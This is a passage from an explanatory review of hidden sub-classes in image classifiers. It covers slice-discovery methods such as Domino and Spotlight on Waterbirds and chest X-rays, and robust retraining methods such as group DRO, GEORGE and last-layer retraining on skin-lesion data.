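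Size is easier to check because radiologists often record it. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: AI Offers 89 Percent Sensitivity for Pneumothorax on CXR* describes a product in routine hospital use that found 60% of all pneumothoraces but 89% of the moderate and large ones. An earlier study, *Commercially available chest radiograph AI tools for detecting airspace disease* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023), tested four products. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Raises Doubt About AI Sensitivity for Smaller and Multiple Findings*, these products detected between 9% and 94% of small pneumothoraces and small collections of fluid around the lung.

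An audit of breast X-rays also separated the effects of overlapping sub-classes. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* reports that a network was more likely to miss architectural distortion, in which breast tissue is pulled out of its normal pattern without an obvious lump, even after the researchers accounted for breast density, race and age. Neither race nor density had a significant association with misses, although density did affect false alarms. An audit of misses by race and density alone would therefore have overlooked this problem.

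## Birds on unusual backgrounds: finding hidden failure groups automatically

A radiologist found the chest-drain problem by happening to recognise a pattern in a network's mistakes. Researchers have since written programs that search for such patterns without being told what they are. They call this search *slice discovery*. A *slice* is a group of inputs that share a property and on which a model may do worse than on the rest. Testing these programs requires data whose hidden sub-classes are already known, so many studies use Waterbirds, a set of altered bird photographs whose makers planted the sub-classes deliberately.

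### How Waterbirds was built

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, started from an existing collection of bird photographs with an outline of each bird. They labelled gulls, pelicans, mallards and other seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird", and everything else "landbird". They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a picture of ocean, lake, bamboo forest or broadleaf forest. In the training images, 95% of the birds in each class had a matching background. In the test images, half of each class appeared on land and half on water, so there were enough unusual combinations to measure.

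| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 |

A standard network trained on the two bird labels had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where it did worst, was only 60.0%. The average looks good because Sagawa and colleagues weighted each test group by its share of the training images. Waterbirds on land have a weight of 1.2%, so a network that got every one of them wrong could still average 98.8%.

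"Waterbird on land" is a hidden sub-class because its images are labeled only "waterbird". It is also controlled, because the researchers chose the backgrounds and know which images belong to it. In ordinary photographs, a gull in a forest might also be farther away or partly behind a branch, just as untreated pneumothoraces may also be smaller, so the cause of an error is ambiguous. Pasting the birds onto backgrounds largely removes that ambiguity. It also makes the benchmark easier than most real problems, because forest and sea look very different.

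These photographs have no positions relative to one another, so their errors can clump only in an embedding.

### Domino and Spotlight

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues described one of the most widely used searches in *Domino* (2022). It needs a trained classifier and a set of labelled images, and has three steps:

1. Turn each image into an embedding, using a separate network such as CLIP. CLIP learned from pictures with captions, so a photograph and a sentence that describes it get similar embeddings.
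2. Sort the images into clusters with a *mixture model*, which assumes that the data come from a fixed number of clusters and estimates what each cluster is like. Domino's model uses the embedding, the true label and the classifier's prediction together.
3. Average the embeddings in each cluster, and pick the phrase from a prepared list whose embedding is most similar to the average.

The second step is what separates Domino from ordinary clustering. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, use the same model and write the quantity it maximises as:

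```
Σi  log  Σj  P(Sj) · P(ui | Sj) · [ P(yi | Sj) · P(ŷi | Sj) ]^γ
```

Here *ui* is the embedding of image *i*, *yi* its label, *ŷi* the classifier's prediction and *Sj* a cluster. The structure resembles Poole's model of a forest map, with the cluster in place of his hidden sub-class. The model treats the embedding, label and prediction as independent once the cluster is known. γ sets the weight given to the label and prediction.

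Suppose the classifier calls a gull in a bamboo forest a landbird. Cluster A holds mostly landbirds in forests, which the classifier gets right. Cluster B holds mostly waterbirds that it mistakes for landbirds. Bamboo dominates the gull's embedding, so the embedding fits A ten times better than B. But only 5% of A are waterbirds, compared with 90% of B, and the classifier predicts "landbird" for 95% of A and 90% of B. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.0475 for A and 0.81 for B, a ratio of 17 to 1 in favour of B. If the clusters are equally large, the overall odds favour A by 10 to 1 when γ is 0, B by 1.7 to 1 when γ is 1, and B by 29 to 1 when γ is 2.

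A high γ therefore collects errors efficiently, but it can also group images that have nothing in common except the error. A low γ gives clusters that look coherent but mix right and wrong answers.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 problems with known slices, in photographs, medical images and time series. It found the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, but still missed it in most.

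Spotlight, which d'Eon and colleagues published in the same year, searches the classifier's own embedding space directly instead of fitting clusters. It uses the *loss*, a number that is high when the classifier gave the correct answer a low probability. Spotlight places a soft-edged sphere among the embeddings, then moves and resizes it until the average loss inside is as high as possible. A minimum size stops the sphere from shrinking onto a single bad mistake. Spotlight then reduces the loss values of the images it has covered and searches again. A person has to look at the images in each sphere and work out what they share.

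Spotlight doesn't need a network that can process captions, so it can be applied to almost any kind of data. But waterbirds mistaken for landbirds and landbirds mistaken for waterbirds both have a high loss, so one sphere may cover both groups unless the classifier's embeddings separate the two.

### Two scores for the same search

Most studies report *Precision@10*. Researchers take the ten most typical images from each cluster. For each known slice, they find the cluster whose ten images include the most from that slice and record the share that belongs to it. They then average these shares over the slices.

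Images outside those ten don't affect the score, and neither do clusters that match nothing. A program that returned 20 clusters, 18 of them meaningless, would get a perfect 1.00 on Waterbirds if the other two each began with ten correct images.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, also measured how much of the whole matching cluster belongs to the slice. These are their results on Waterbirds for one of the networks they audited:

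| Method | Precision@10 | Share of the whole cluster |
|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Domino | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| k-means clustering | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The most typical images in Domino's clusters were usually the right ones, but five sixths of all the images in those clusters were not. On an ordinary network, Domino scored 0.53 and 0.05. The clusters from Spotlight and k-means were not much better than random samples, since the two minority groups make up about 1% and 4% of the training images.

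Yet Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *GH-ESD* that Domino reaches a Precision@10 of 1.00 on the same benchmark. The two studies audited different networks and may also have searched different images. In the official validation set, half of the birds are on the unusual background. Konforti and colleagues drew a new validation set from the training images, where only 5% are, because the balanced set would have given away information about the answer. If Zhang and colleagues used the official set, their search had far more examples to find. The 5% version is harder but closer to practice, because nobody can balance a test set by a property they don't know about.

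### What later methods changed

Each of four recent methods alters a different part of Domino's procedure.

**Clustering concepts.** CB-SLICE works on a *concept bottleneck model*, a network that first predicts properties a person can name and then predicts the class from those properties alone. For Waterbirds, Konforti and colleagues used 112 properties of birds' bodies, plus the background. For each misclassified image, CB-SLICE changes one predicted property at a time and measures how much the class prediction changes. It keeps the properties with the largest effect, clusters the misclassified images by them, and describes each cluster by the properties that determine which images belong to it.

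One cluster contained landbirds that the network had misclassified as waterbirds after wrongly predicting that they were medium-sized. About 94% of the birds recorded as medium-sized were waterbirds, so the mistake about size led to the mistake about class. The network correctly classified roughly 80% of landbirds on water, so the background alone did not determine the classification. Grouping the errors by background would have missed the effect of size.

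CB-SLICE's advantage over Domino in the table comes partly from clustering only the errors, among which minority groups are common, while Domino also has to sort the correctly classified images. CB-SLICE also needs labels for every property and usually a specially trained network. An audit of that network may not apply to the one already in use.

**Testing descriptions on single objects.** A street scene may contain one missed bicycle and nine correctly detected cars, so the error rate for the whole image is a poor measure of errors on bicycles. GH-ESD works on one object at a time, and reverses Domino's order by starting with the descriptions. A language model uses general knowledge and captions of the images to propose conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, then scores "yes" and "no"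 as answers to whether each object meets the condition. The program turns these two scores into a number between 0 and 1, and keeps the condition if errors become more common as that number rises.

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues assembled more than 12,000 images of street scenes, everyday objects and faces. Three researchers defined 42 kinds of failure, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to them. On the detection part, GH-ESD had a Precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best competitor, HiBug2, which searches combinations of short tags. GH-ESD also gave people far fewer slices to read, 102 compared with HiBug2's 3,666. Most of the benefit came from general knowledge. Conditions from that source alone scored 0.62, compared with 0.21 for those from the captions alone.

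The benchmark is easier than the real problem because Zhang and colleagues replaced every error outside the 42 categories with the correct answer, so every remaining error had a known explanation. For one comparison, they also used the same language model to propose conditions and to judge whether those conditions matched the experts' categories.

The test for rising errors is also loose. It computes a slope for each window of objects with similar scores, and only the steepest slope has to exceed 0.2. A window can hold as few as five objects. If their scores are 0.80, 0.82, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.88, and only the last object is an error, the slope is 10. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter test based on rank correlation, with a correction for testing many conditions, and got about equally good results.

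**Adding reports and records.** Liu and colleagues joined the embedding of each chest X-ray to embeddings of the radiologist's report and of technical data such as the direction of the view. They planted three kinds of failure in small classifiers:

- For pneumothorax, they made tubes and other devices more common in X-rays without the condition, the reverse of the chest-drain case.
- For an enlarged heart, they made side views rare, at 2% of the positive training cases.
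- For a classifier that detected any abnormality, they gave 30% of the abnormal frontal views the wrong label.

They trained and audited a classifier 100 times for each failure, with 300 test images each time. The table gives the average Precision@10:

| Information used in the search | Devices | Rare side views | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and technical data | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
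| Image, report and technical data | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Technical data alone | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| No search: all misclassified images | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Adding information helped only when it was relevant. Technical data alone did best on side views because they include the view, which an auditor could have checked without a search. For wrong labels, searching the images was no better than taking all the errors together. The scores are also somewhat high because Liu and colleagues allowed up to five clusters and reported the one with the highest Precision@10. A hospital could not choose a cluster this way without already knowing the hidden groups.

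The reports were more useful for describing the clusters. The program searched for words that were more common in the reports for a cluster of errors than in those for correctly classified images of the same class. It found "tube" and "line" for the devices, and "lateral" for the side views. For the wrong labels it found "portable", which is relevant because portable X-rays are frontal views.

**Removing the main object.** The embedding of a dog photograph mostly reflects the dog. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, wanted clusters that reflected the surroundings. Their method runs the classifier, embeds the images, subtracts each class's average embedding, clusters what remains, and prompts a vision-language model to describe ten images from each cluster in five words.

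They tested the method on 887 photographs of 93 dog breeds. The classifier got 90% of the photographs right. The method found nine clusters, such as dogs in snow and dogs on furniture, and left 53% of the images unclustered. Accuracy was lowest, at 71%, in a cluster of 14 images with cluttered backgrounds and blur. The classifier got four of these wrong, compared with the 1.4 expected from its overall accuracy. A cluster of that size, picked in advance, would have at least four errors by chance about 4% of the time, and the probability is higher when picking the worst of nine clusters. The blur may well matter, but 14 images are too few to show that it does.

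When Alblas and colleagues added artificial rain, snow, blur or black bars to the photographs, the clusters closely matched the type of damage. For 289 images of military vehicles, the clusters mostly matched the three source videos. Accuracy was 44% in one cluster, nearly all of which came from a single video. That video was of poor quality, but the description was "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting". Frames from one video share many features, so the clusters could not show which of them caused the errors.

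### Differences behind one confidence score

Slice discovery identifies particular groups. In *Beyond Calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2023) instead asked how much variation in difficulty a classifier's confidence scores hide overall. They define the *grouping loss* as the part of a classifier's loss that comes from giving easy and hard inputs the same confidence.

Let *S* be the stated confidence and *Q* the true chance that the answer is right for a particular input. If the penalty for each answer is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the average penalty has three parts:

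```
Average penalty  =  calibration loss  +  grouping loss  +  unavoidable loss

Grouping loss    =  average of  Var( Q | S )
```

In the parkland example, a confidence of 84% everywhere matches the overall accuracy, so the calibration loss is zero. But accuracy is 40% in the parks, which make up a fifth of the total, and 95% elsewhere. The grouping loss is therefore 0.2 × (0.40 − 0.84)² + 0.8 × (0.95 − 0.84)², or 0.048. The average penalty is 0.84 × 0.16, or 0.134, so the grouping loss makes up 36% of it.

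The correlation between the errors of two pixels in one patch was also 0.36 in this example. The two figures match because both are the variance of accuracy across sub-classes divided by the variance of a single error. The match is exact only when the classifier is calibrated and gives every input the same confidence, but in general, differences in accuracy that a confidence score hides make errors cluster when similar inputs lie together.

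Nobody can observe *Q*, because each input has only one outcome. Perez-Lebel and colleagues take inputs with similar confidence, divide them into regions of the embedding space, and compare accuracy between regions. This gives a lower bound on how much *Q* varies, since it misses any differences inside a region. Accuracy in small regions also varies by chance. If every input had an 84% chance of being right, accuracy across regions of 20 inputs would have a variance of about 0.134 / 20, or 0.007, which has to be subtracted from the estimate. They found grouping loss in modern networks for both images and text, especially on data that differed from the training data.

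A large estimated grouping loss is a reason to look for slices, but a small one is weaker evidence that there are none, because the estimate depends on how well the regions separate the sub-classes.

### How a search can mislead

Searches that use the classifier's mistakes can return meaningless groups. If 100 errors are scattered at random among 1,000 images, Domino's model can still put most of them into one cluster when γ is high enough. That cluster's error rate will be close to 100%, and someone who looks at 20 of its images will probably see something that several have in common. Domino's low share in the Waterbirds table shows that even a cluster with convincing typical members can consist mostly of other kinds of images.

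People then have to interpret the clusters. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 people groups of images from slice-discovery programs and asked where they thought an object detector did badly. The programs helped somewhat compared with a simple baseline, but people still formed wrong hypotheses. Someone who sees ten misclassified gulls in bamboo might suspect a problem with gulls, with bamboo or with small birds, and couldn't tell which from the ten pictures alone.

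Automatic descriptions don't remove the problem. Konforti and colleagues show a cluster of misclassified women's faces for which Domino's method suggested the word "man" and another method suggested "native". Both words came from a separate language-and-image network, which had no access to the reasons for the classifier's errors.

A search can also miss a slice because the embedding doesn't capture the relevant difference. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* avoids embeddings for this reason. The program measures how much of each X-ray is broad, smooth variation and how much is fine detail and noise, then clusters the X-rays by those proportions. The researchers trained classifiers on images from one American hospital system and tested them on images from elsewhere.

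On one set of test images, the overall AUC for detecting fluid around the lungs was 0.835. No group defined by age, sex or view had an AUC below 0.824, but the X-rays with unusual profiles had an AUC of only 0.645. The researchers had formed this group by merging many clusters of fewer than ten images, so it contains many different kinds of image. In two of the nine tests on outside data, the unusual X-rays had a higher AUC than the rest.

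The researchers compared their method with recorded attributes and with programs that detect unfamiliar inputs, but not with Domino, Spotlight or any other embedding-based search. Their results show that fine image texture can predict failure, but not that embeddings would have missed it. In the dog experiment, embeddings from a general-purpose network separated rain from blur quite well. The objection is probably stronger against methods such as Spotlight that use the classifier's own embeddings, because training may have removed fine texture from them.

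Mansouri (2026), in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, ran a blind search on Waterbirds. The search used the bird labels and a rough measure of "water versus land" from CLIP, but no background labels. On fresh test images, the classifier was right on 98.8% of the group the search selected. That group was 97.0% landbirds on land, the largest and easiest group.

The program searched for images whose predictions carried little information about the class beyond what the background could supply, rather than for errors. For each image, its measure multiplies the part of the class score that the background can't explain by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability of one class. That factor is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.01 or 0.99, so confident predictions get a low value regardless of the background.

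Mansouri's control makes this explanation plausible. When a random direction replaced "water versus land", the search found a group with similarly low information, and 94.4% of it was again landbirds on land, so the background measure may have contributed little. A search for high loss instead selected a group that was 58.4% landbirds on water. Mansouri acknowledges that the experiment can't separate confidence from reliance on the background.

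### Confirming a slice on fresh data

Like a suspected sub-class on a map, a slice needs testing on data that played no part in finding it. The auditor should fix the definition first:

1. Write the slice as a rule that doesn't mention the classifier's answer, such as "waterbirds in front of forest". A rule that uses the prediction would select errors again.
2. Take fresh images, and have someone who can't see the predictions mark which ones fit the rule. They should come from different videos, patients or places, since near-copies of the old images would repeat the old result.
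3. Compare the error rate on the marked images with that on other images of the same class. Include all the marked images, not only those that resemble the original cluster.
4. Use a stricter threshold if there are many slices to test.

The number of images needed depends on the classifier's error rate in the slice. If it gets 20 of 50 fresh images wrong, the error rate is 40%, with a 95% margin of about 14 points, which is enough to distinguish it from a 10% error rate on the rest of the class. If the true rate in the slice is 15%, it takes about 200 images to reduce the margin to 5 points, and that many may be hard to collect for a rare kind of input.

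A confirmed difference still doesn't establish the cause. For that, someone has to change the suspected property and leave everything else alone. In a separate experiment, Mansouri did this with Waterbirds by moving each test bird to a new background. Half of the new pictures had the same type of background as before, to check whether the editing itself did any harm. The table shows average accuracy for five networks:

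| Group | Original image | New background, same type | New background, opposite type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 92.0% | 93.2% | 40.6% |
| Landbirds on land | 98.9% | 99.3% | 72.6% |
| Waterbirds on land | 42.3% | 40.6% | 92.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 71.3% | 72.3% | 99.2% |

Editing alone changed accuracy little, while switching the background between land and water changed it by 27 to 53 points. This is strong evidence that the background causes the errors. Accuracy for waterbirds on water is 92.0%, but the networks depend on the water to recognise them. A search for errors would miss this weakness if the test images contained no unusual combinations of bird and background.

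The swap is easy here because the backgrounds were pasted in to begin with. It is much harder to change the age of a forest in a satellite image, or to remove a chest drain from an X-ray without leaving traces a network could detect.

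## Skin-lesion photographs: retraining without sub-class labels

An auditor who has confirmed a weak sub-class still has to repair the classifier. Researchers often test repairs on the ISIC archive, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs from many medical groups. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) explains that one contributor, who studied moles in children, placed large coloured patches next to healthy moles. The class "benign" therefore has two hidden sub-classes, lesions with a patch and lesions without one, and a network can classify the first kind correctly from the patch alone.

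Sohoni and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, trained a network on ISIC images in which about half of the benign lesions had a patch. Its AUC for telling malignant from benign lesions was 0.957. The AUC fell to 0.922 when the benign lesions were limited to those without patches, and to 0.875 when they were narrowed further to those that needed a biopsy to diagnose. The overall AUC is a weighted average over the benign sub-classes, so the AUC for lesions with patches must have been about 0.99.

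Sohoni and colleagues designed their method, GEORGE, to raise the lower figures without anyone labelling the patches. It combines clustering with a training objective called *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO).

### Training for the worst group

Standard training looks for the network with the lowest average loss over all training examples. Group DRO looks for the one with the lowest loss on its worst group:

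```
Standard training:   minimise   Σg  pg · Lg(θ)
Group DRO:           minimise   max over g of  Lg(θ)
```

Here *θ* stands for the network's internal numbers, *Lg* is the average loss on group *g*, and *pg* is that group's share of the training data.

The two objectives can favour different models. Model A below is the forest classifier from the earlier example, and Model B is an invented alternative. Error rates stand in for the loss.

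| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the common 90% | 2% | 7% |
| Error on the rare 10% | 62% | 20% |
| Average error | 8.0% | 8.3% |
| Worst-group error | 62% | 20% |
| Correlation between errors in one patch of ground | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Average error after a majority vote of three pixels | 6.9% | 2.3% |

Standard training favours A and group DRO favours B. The last two rows are calculated with the formulas derived from Poole's model. B makes slightly more errors than A, but its errors hardly cluster, so combining neighbouring pixels removes most of them.

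Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight during training. After each batch of examples from a group, they multiply that group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, then rescale all the weights to sum to 1. The size of the network's next adjustment depends on the group's weight, so groups with a high loss have more influence.

Large networks can memorise their training images, and group DRO then has nothing left to improve because the loss is close to zero in every group. This happened on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs used to train networks to recognise blond hair, in which under 1% of the training images show blond men. Worst-group accuracy on new photographs was 41.1% with both group DRO and standard training. Sagawa and colleagues then prevented memorisation by adding a strong penalty on large weights. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% with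 group DRO but fell to 37.8% with standard training.

They also added a term, *C*/√*n*, to each group's loss, where *n* is the number of training images in the group and *C* is a constant to tune. The term compensates for networks' tendency to memorise small groups. On Waterbirds, the altered bird photographs, it is about eight times larger for the smallest group than for the largest. Adding the term raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

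Fixed weights that make every group count equally are simpler than group DRO, but they don't account for how hard each group is to learn. They did nearly as well on Waterbirds (88.0%, compared with 91.4% for a fully tuned group DRO). On a sentence-comparison task, however, their worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, below the 66.4% from standard training and the 77.7% from group DRO.

### Clusters in place of labels

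Group DRO requires a group label for every training image. GEORGE replaces these labels with clusters:

1. Train a network on the broad classes in the usual way.
2. Take its embeddings of the training images and cluster them separately within each class.
3. Train again with group DRO, treating each cluster as a group.
4. Of the versions saved during training, keep the one with the highest accuracy on its worst cluster in the *validation set*, which is data set aside for choosing between models.

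Poole had also proposed estimating sub-classes by grouping similar measurements, but he wanted to use them in a probability model. Sohoni and colleagues proved that if each sub-class has a Gaussian distribution in a known embedding space, training with estimated sub-classes approaches the best possible worst-group loss as fast as training with true ones. Real embeddings may not meet that condition.

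The experiments compared GEORGE with standard training and with group DRO, which was given the true sub-class labels. The digits task was to separate 0–4 from 5–9, with 95% of the 8s removed.

| | Standard training | GEORGE | Group DRO with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: worst group | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
| Waterbirds: average | 97.3% | 95.7% | 92.7% |
| CelebA: worst group | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
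| CelebA: average | 95.7% | 94.6% | 92.8% |
| Digits: worst group | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| ISIC: AUC without patches | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.923 |
| ISIC: overall AUC | 0.957 | 0.927 | 0.933 |

Sohoni and colleagues report an improvement of "up to 22 points", which is larger than any in the table. It comes from a Waterbirds experiment in which unusual backgrounds were much more common in the validation set than in the training set. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.7% to 83.3%. They argue that such a difference is realistic in many situations, but someone who doesn't know about a sub-class can't arrange for it.

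The result on CelebA was weak because sub-classes overlapped in the embedding. The cluster that best matched blond men contained 88% of them, but they made up only 14% of the cluster. If the network got 40% of those men right and 90% of everyone else in the cluster, accuracy for the whole cluster would be 83%, and group DRO would be unlikely to give it a high weight.

Embeddings from a separate network, pretrained on a large image collection, gave a much purer cluster: 93% of its images showed blond men. Worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%, close to the result with true labels. But on the other datasets, the classifier's own embeddings worked better.

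### Why it did not help with skin lesions

GEORGE found the ISIC sub-classes almost perfectly. When Sohoni and colleagues merged the clusters without patches, over 99% of the images in them had no patch, and the merged clusters contained over 97% of all the images without patches. In 70% of runs, GEORGE also split the lesions without patches into an easier group and a harder one. At least 77% of the harder group had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in each of the other clusters. This split shows that the overall AUC of 0.957 overstates how well the network separates malignant lesions from the difficult benign ones.

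Retraining didn't improve the result on lesions without patches, even with the true sub-class labels, so poor clustering can't be the reason. These lesions may be harder to classify, since doctors needed a biopsy to diagnose about half of them. If so, giving them more weight in training would help little.

Retraining can also do harm. Under GEORGE, the AUC for lesions with patches fell from about 0.99 to about 0.94, by the same weighted average as before. Group DRO optimizes only for the worst group, so performance on the others can fall even when the worst group can't improve.

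None of these figures measures the most dangerous mistake, calling a malignant lesion benign because there is a patch beside it. The archive's patches accompany healthy moles, so the test images don't show how often this would happen. *S²COPE* (2026) reports a direct test of a small classifier on top of a large pretrained vision-language model. When the researchers inserted a patch into malignant images that the classifier had got right, it got 74.9% of them wrong.

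The researchers tried to correct this by removing images with patches from the training data. A program described the contents of each image, using phrases such as "green circular patch", without being told that patches mattered, but the researchers used patch labels to choose which descriptions to filter on. Retraining on the remaining images reduced the error rate only to 59.9%. The filter had caught 83.4% of the images with patches, and the rest may have been enough to preserve much of the link between patches and benign lesions.

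In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026), researchers covered each patch by hand with clean skin copied from elsewhere in the image, then used the edited images to correct the network. This keeps the lesion as a training example, but someone has to know that the patches are a problem.

### Splitting the class and collecting more data

Once people know what a sub-class is, they can label it. A network could learn three classes, "malignant", "benign with patch" and "benign without patch", and a program could add the last two probabilities to get the probability that a lesion is benign. This prevents the network from treating two different kinds of image as one. But experts have to relabel the training data, and a rare sub-class still contributes little to the average loss even with its own label.

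Collecting more images of the rare sub-class increases its weight and, unlike repeating old images, adds new information. Random collection is slow. Waterbirds on land are 56 of the 4,795 training images, so finding another 100 at that rate would take about 8,600 new photographs. Looking in places where the sub-class is common is much quicker.

An easier way to balance the groups is to discard images from the larger ones. On Waterbirds, this leaves 56 images in each of four groups, or 224 in total. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports that networks trained on such a subset still had a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%. The networks had already learned general visual features from a much larger collection, so having only 224 images may be less of a handicap than it seems.

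A hard sub-class may need more than an equal share of the training data. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) studies how the proportions of sub-groups affect performance and uses the results to improve robustness.

All these ways of balancing sub-classes require sub-class labels. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites evidence that balancing the broad classes alone, which doesn't require those labels, can help weak groups. This will do little for a weak sub-class whose broad class is already common.

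### Training twice

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) used a network's mistakes as a rough guide to which sub-classes it classified poorly. They trained a network briefly, listed the training images it got wrong, and then trained a second network with those images repeated many times. The first round has to be short because a network that has memorised its training images makes no mistakes on them.

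On Waterbirds, the list contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), but they made up only 19.1% of the list, which implies about 256 listed images. If each listed image counts 50 times, waterbirds on land rise from 1.2% of the training data to about 14%. It hardly matters which images from each group are on the list. When Liu and colleagues replaced each listed image with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%.

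The method should work less well when labels are unreliable. If someone mistakenly labelled a benign lesion malignant, the first network may well classify it as benign, and the second network then trains on the wrong label many times.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer classifies an input by taking a weighted sum of the features in its embedding. Suppose one feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and another is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. If the weights are 1 and 2, a gull in a forest scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the network classifies it as a landbird. Changing the weights to 2 and 0.2 raises the score to 1.8, which corrects the error without changing the rest of the network.

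Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether a network with standard training had already learned the features for birds. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.8%, but 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds but was giving too much weight to the background.

As a remedy, they discard the last layer and train a new one on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group. They repeat this with ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. The table compares the methods, with a dash where they gave no figure.

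| Method | Where it uses group labels | Waterbirds: worst / average | CelebA: worst / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Nowhere | 74.9% / 98.1% | 46.9% / 95.3% |
| Just Train Twice | Choosing the model | 86.7% / 93.3% | 81.1% / 88.0% |
| Discarding images to balance groups | Training and choosing | 89.1% / – | 85.6% / – |
| Group DRO | Training and choosing | 91.4% / 93.5% | 88.9% / 92.9% |
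| New last layer | Held-out set only | 92.9% / 94.2% | 88.3% / 91.3% |

Last-layer retraining does about as well as group DRO with far fewer group labels and much less computing. Every method that improved worst-group accuracy lowered average accuracy, and Just Train Twice lost over 7 points on CelebA. How much this matters depends on the use. A screening clinic might accept more false alarms on easy benign lesions to find more cancers, but the ISIC results show that it could get the false alarms without finding more cancers.

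Last-layer retraining changes only how the network uses its features, so it can't separate a rare lesion from an ordinary mole if the features don't distinguish them.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly confirmed that last-layer retraining is a strong and simple method. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that it generally kept average accuracy close to that of standard training in tests on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. The method of balancing the broad classes affected accuracy on the worst group much more than the average, though discarding images consistently lowered the average because too little data remained.

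*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports that its method, which shapes the embedding during training, had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and two other image datasets. The main comparison covers only methods that use group labels throughout, so it doesn't show how accurate a method can be without them.

Large pretrained models offer another way to estimate the groups. In *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025), a model that links pictures to text first infers the misleading attribute, such as the background. The researchers then train only the model's text prompt, which is an even smaller change than a new last layer.

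The clearest figures on estimated groups come from tabular data rather than images. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) describes a method for adapting large pretrained models to such data. Across five benchmarks, the method's worst-group accuracy averaged 72.6% with estimated groups and 73.7% with true ones. This gap of about one point is far smaller than GEORGE's 36-point gap on CelebA. However, an average can hide a large failure on one benchmark, and sub-classes may be easier to identify from table columns than from pixels.

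### Choosing a model without group labels

Most methods meant to work without group labels still use some to choose settings, such as how long to train and how often to repeat the difficult images. Researchers usually pick the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on a group-labelled validation set. Liu and colleagues measured how much this contributes by choosing the settings of Just Train Twice for average accuracy instead. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Most of the method's benefit therefore depended on the validation set's group labels.

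*Change is Hard* (2023), a large comparison of methods, cites a similar loss of over 20% when researchers chose models by average accuracy. When the sub-classes are unknown, it falls back on choosing models by accuracy on the worst broad class. Later work has continued to use group labels to choose models. The 2025 paper on embedding regularisation acknowledges that all the methods it compares rely on group information to select the final model. *ProME* (2026) trains without group labels, but its benchmarks still provide them in the validation set.

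GEORGE is an exception because it chooses by the worst cluster. With the same training, choosing by the true groups instead would have raised its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 76.2% to 83.8%.

Even a few labels can help a lot. When Liu and colleagues cut the Waterbirds validation set to a tenth of its size, or 119 images, Just Train Twice still reached 86.9%. At a twentieth, it fell to 76.0%. With sets this small, the choice of model depends partly on luck. If a rare group is a tenth of 119 images, a single photograph changes its measured accuracy by about 8 points. Labelling a few hundred images is probably worth the effort for someone who has already found a weak sub-class by slice discovery, but it doesn't help with a sub-class that nobody suspects.

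### Sub-classes missing from the training data

Group DRO can't reduce the loss on a group that has no training images. The training set has no photographs of malignant lesions with coloured patches, and reweighting the existing photographs won't make up for their absence. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* that earlier methods often assume the same groups appear in training and in use.

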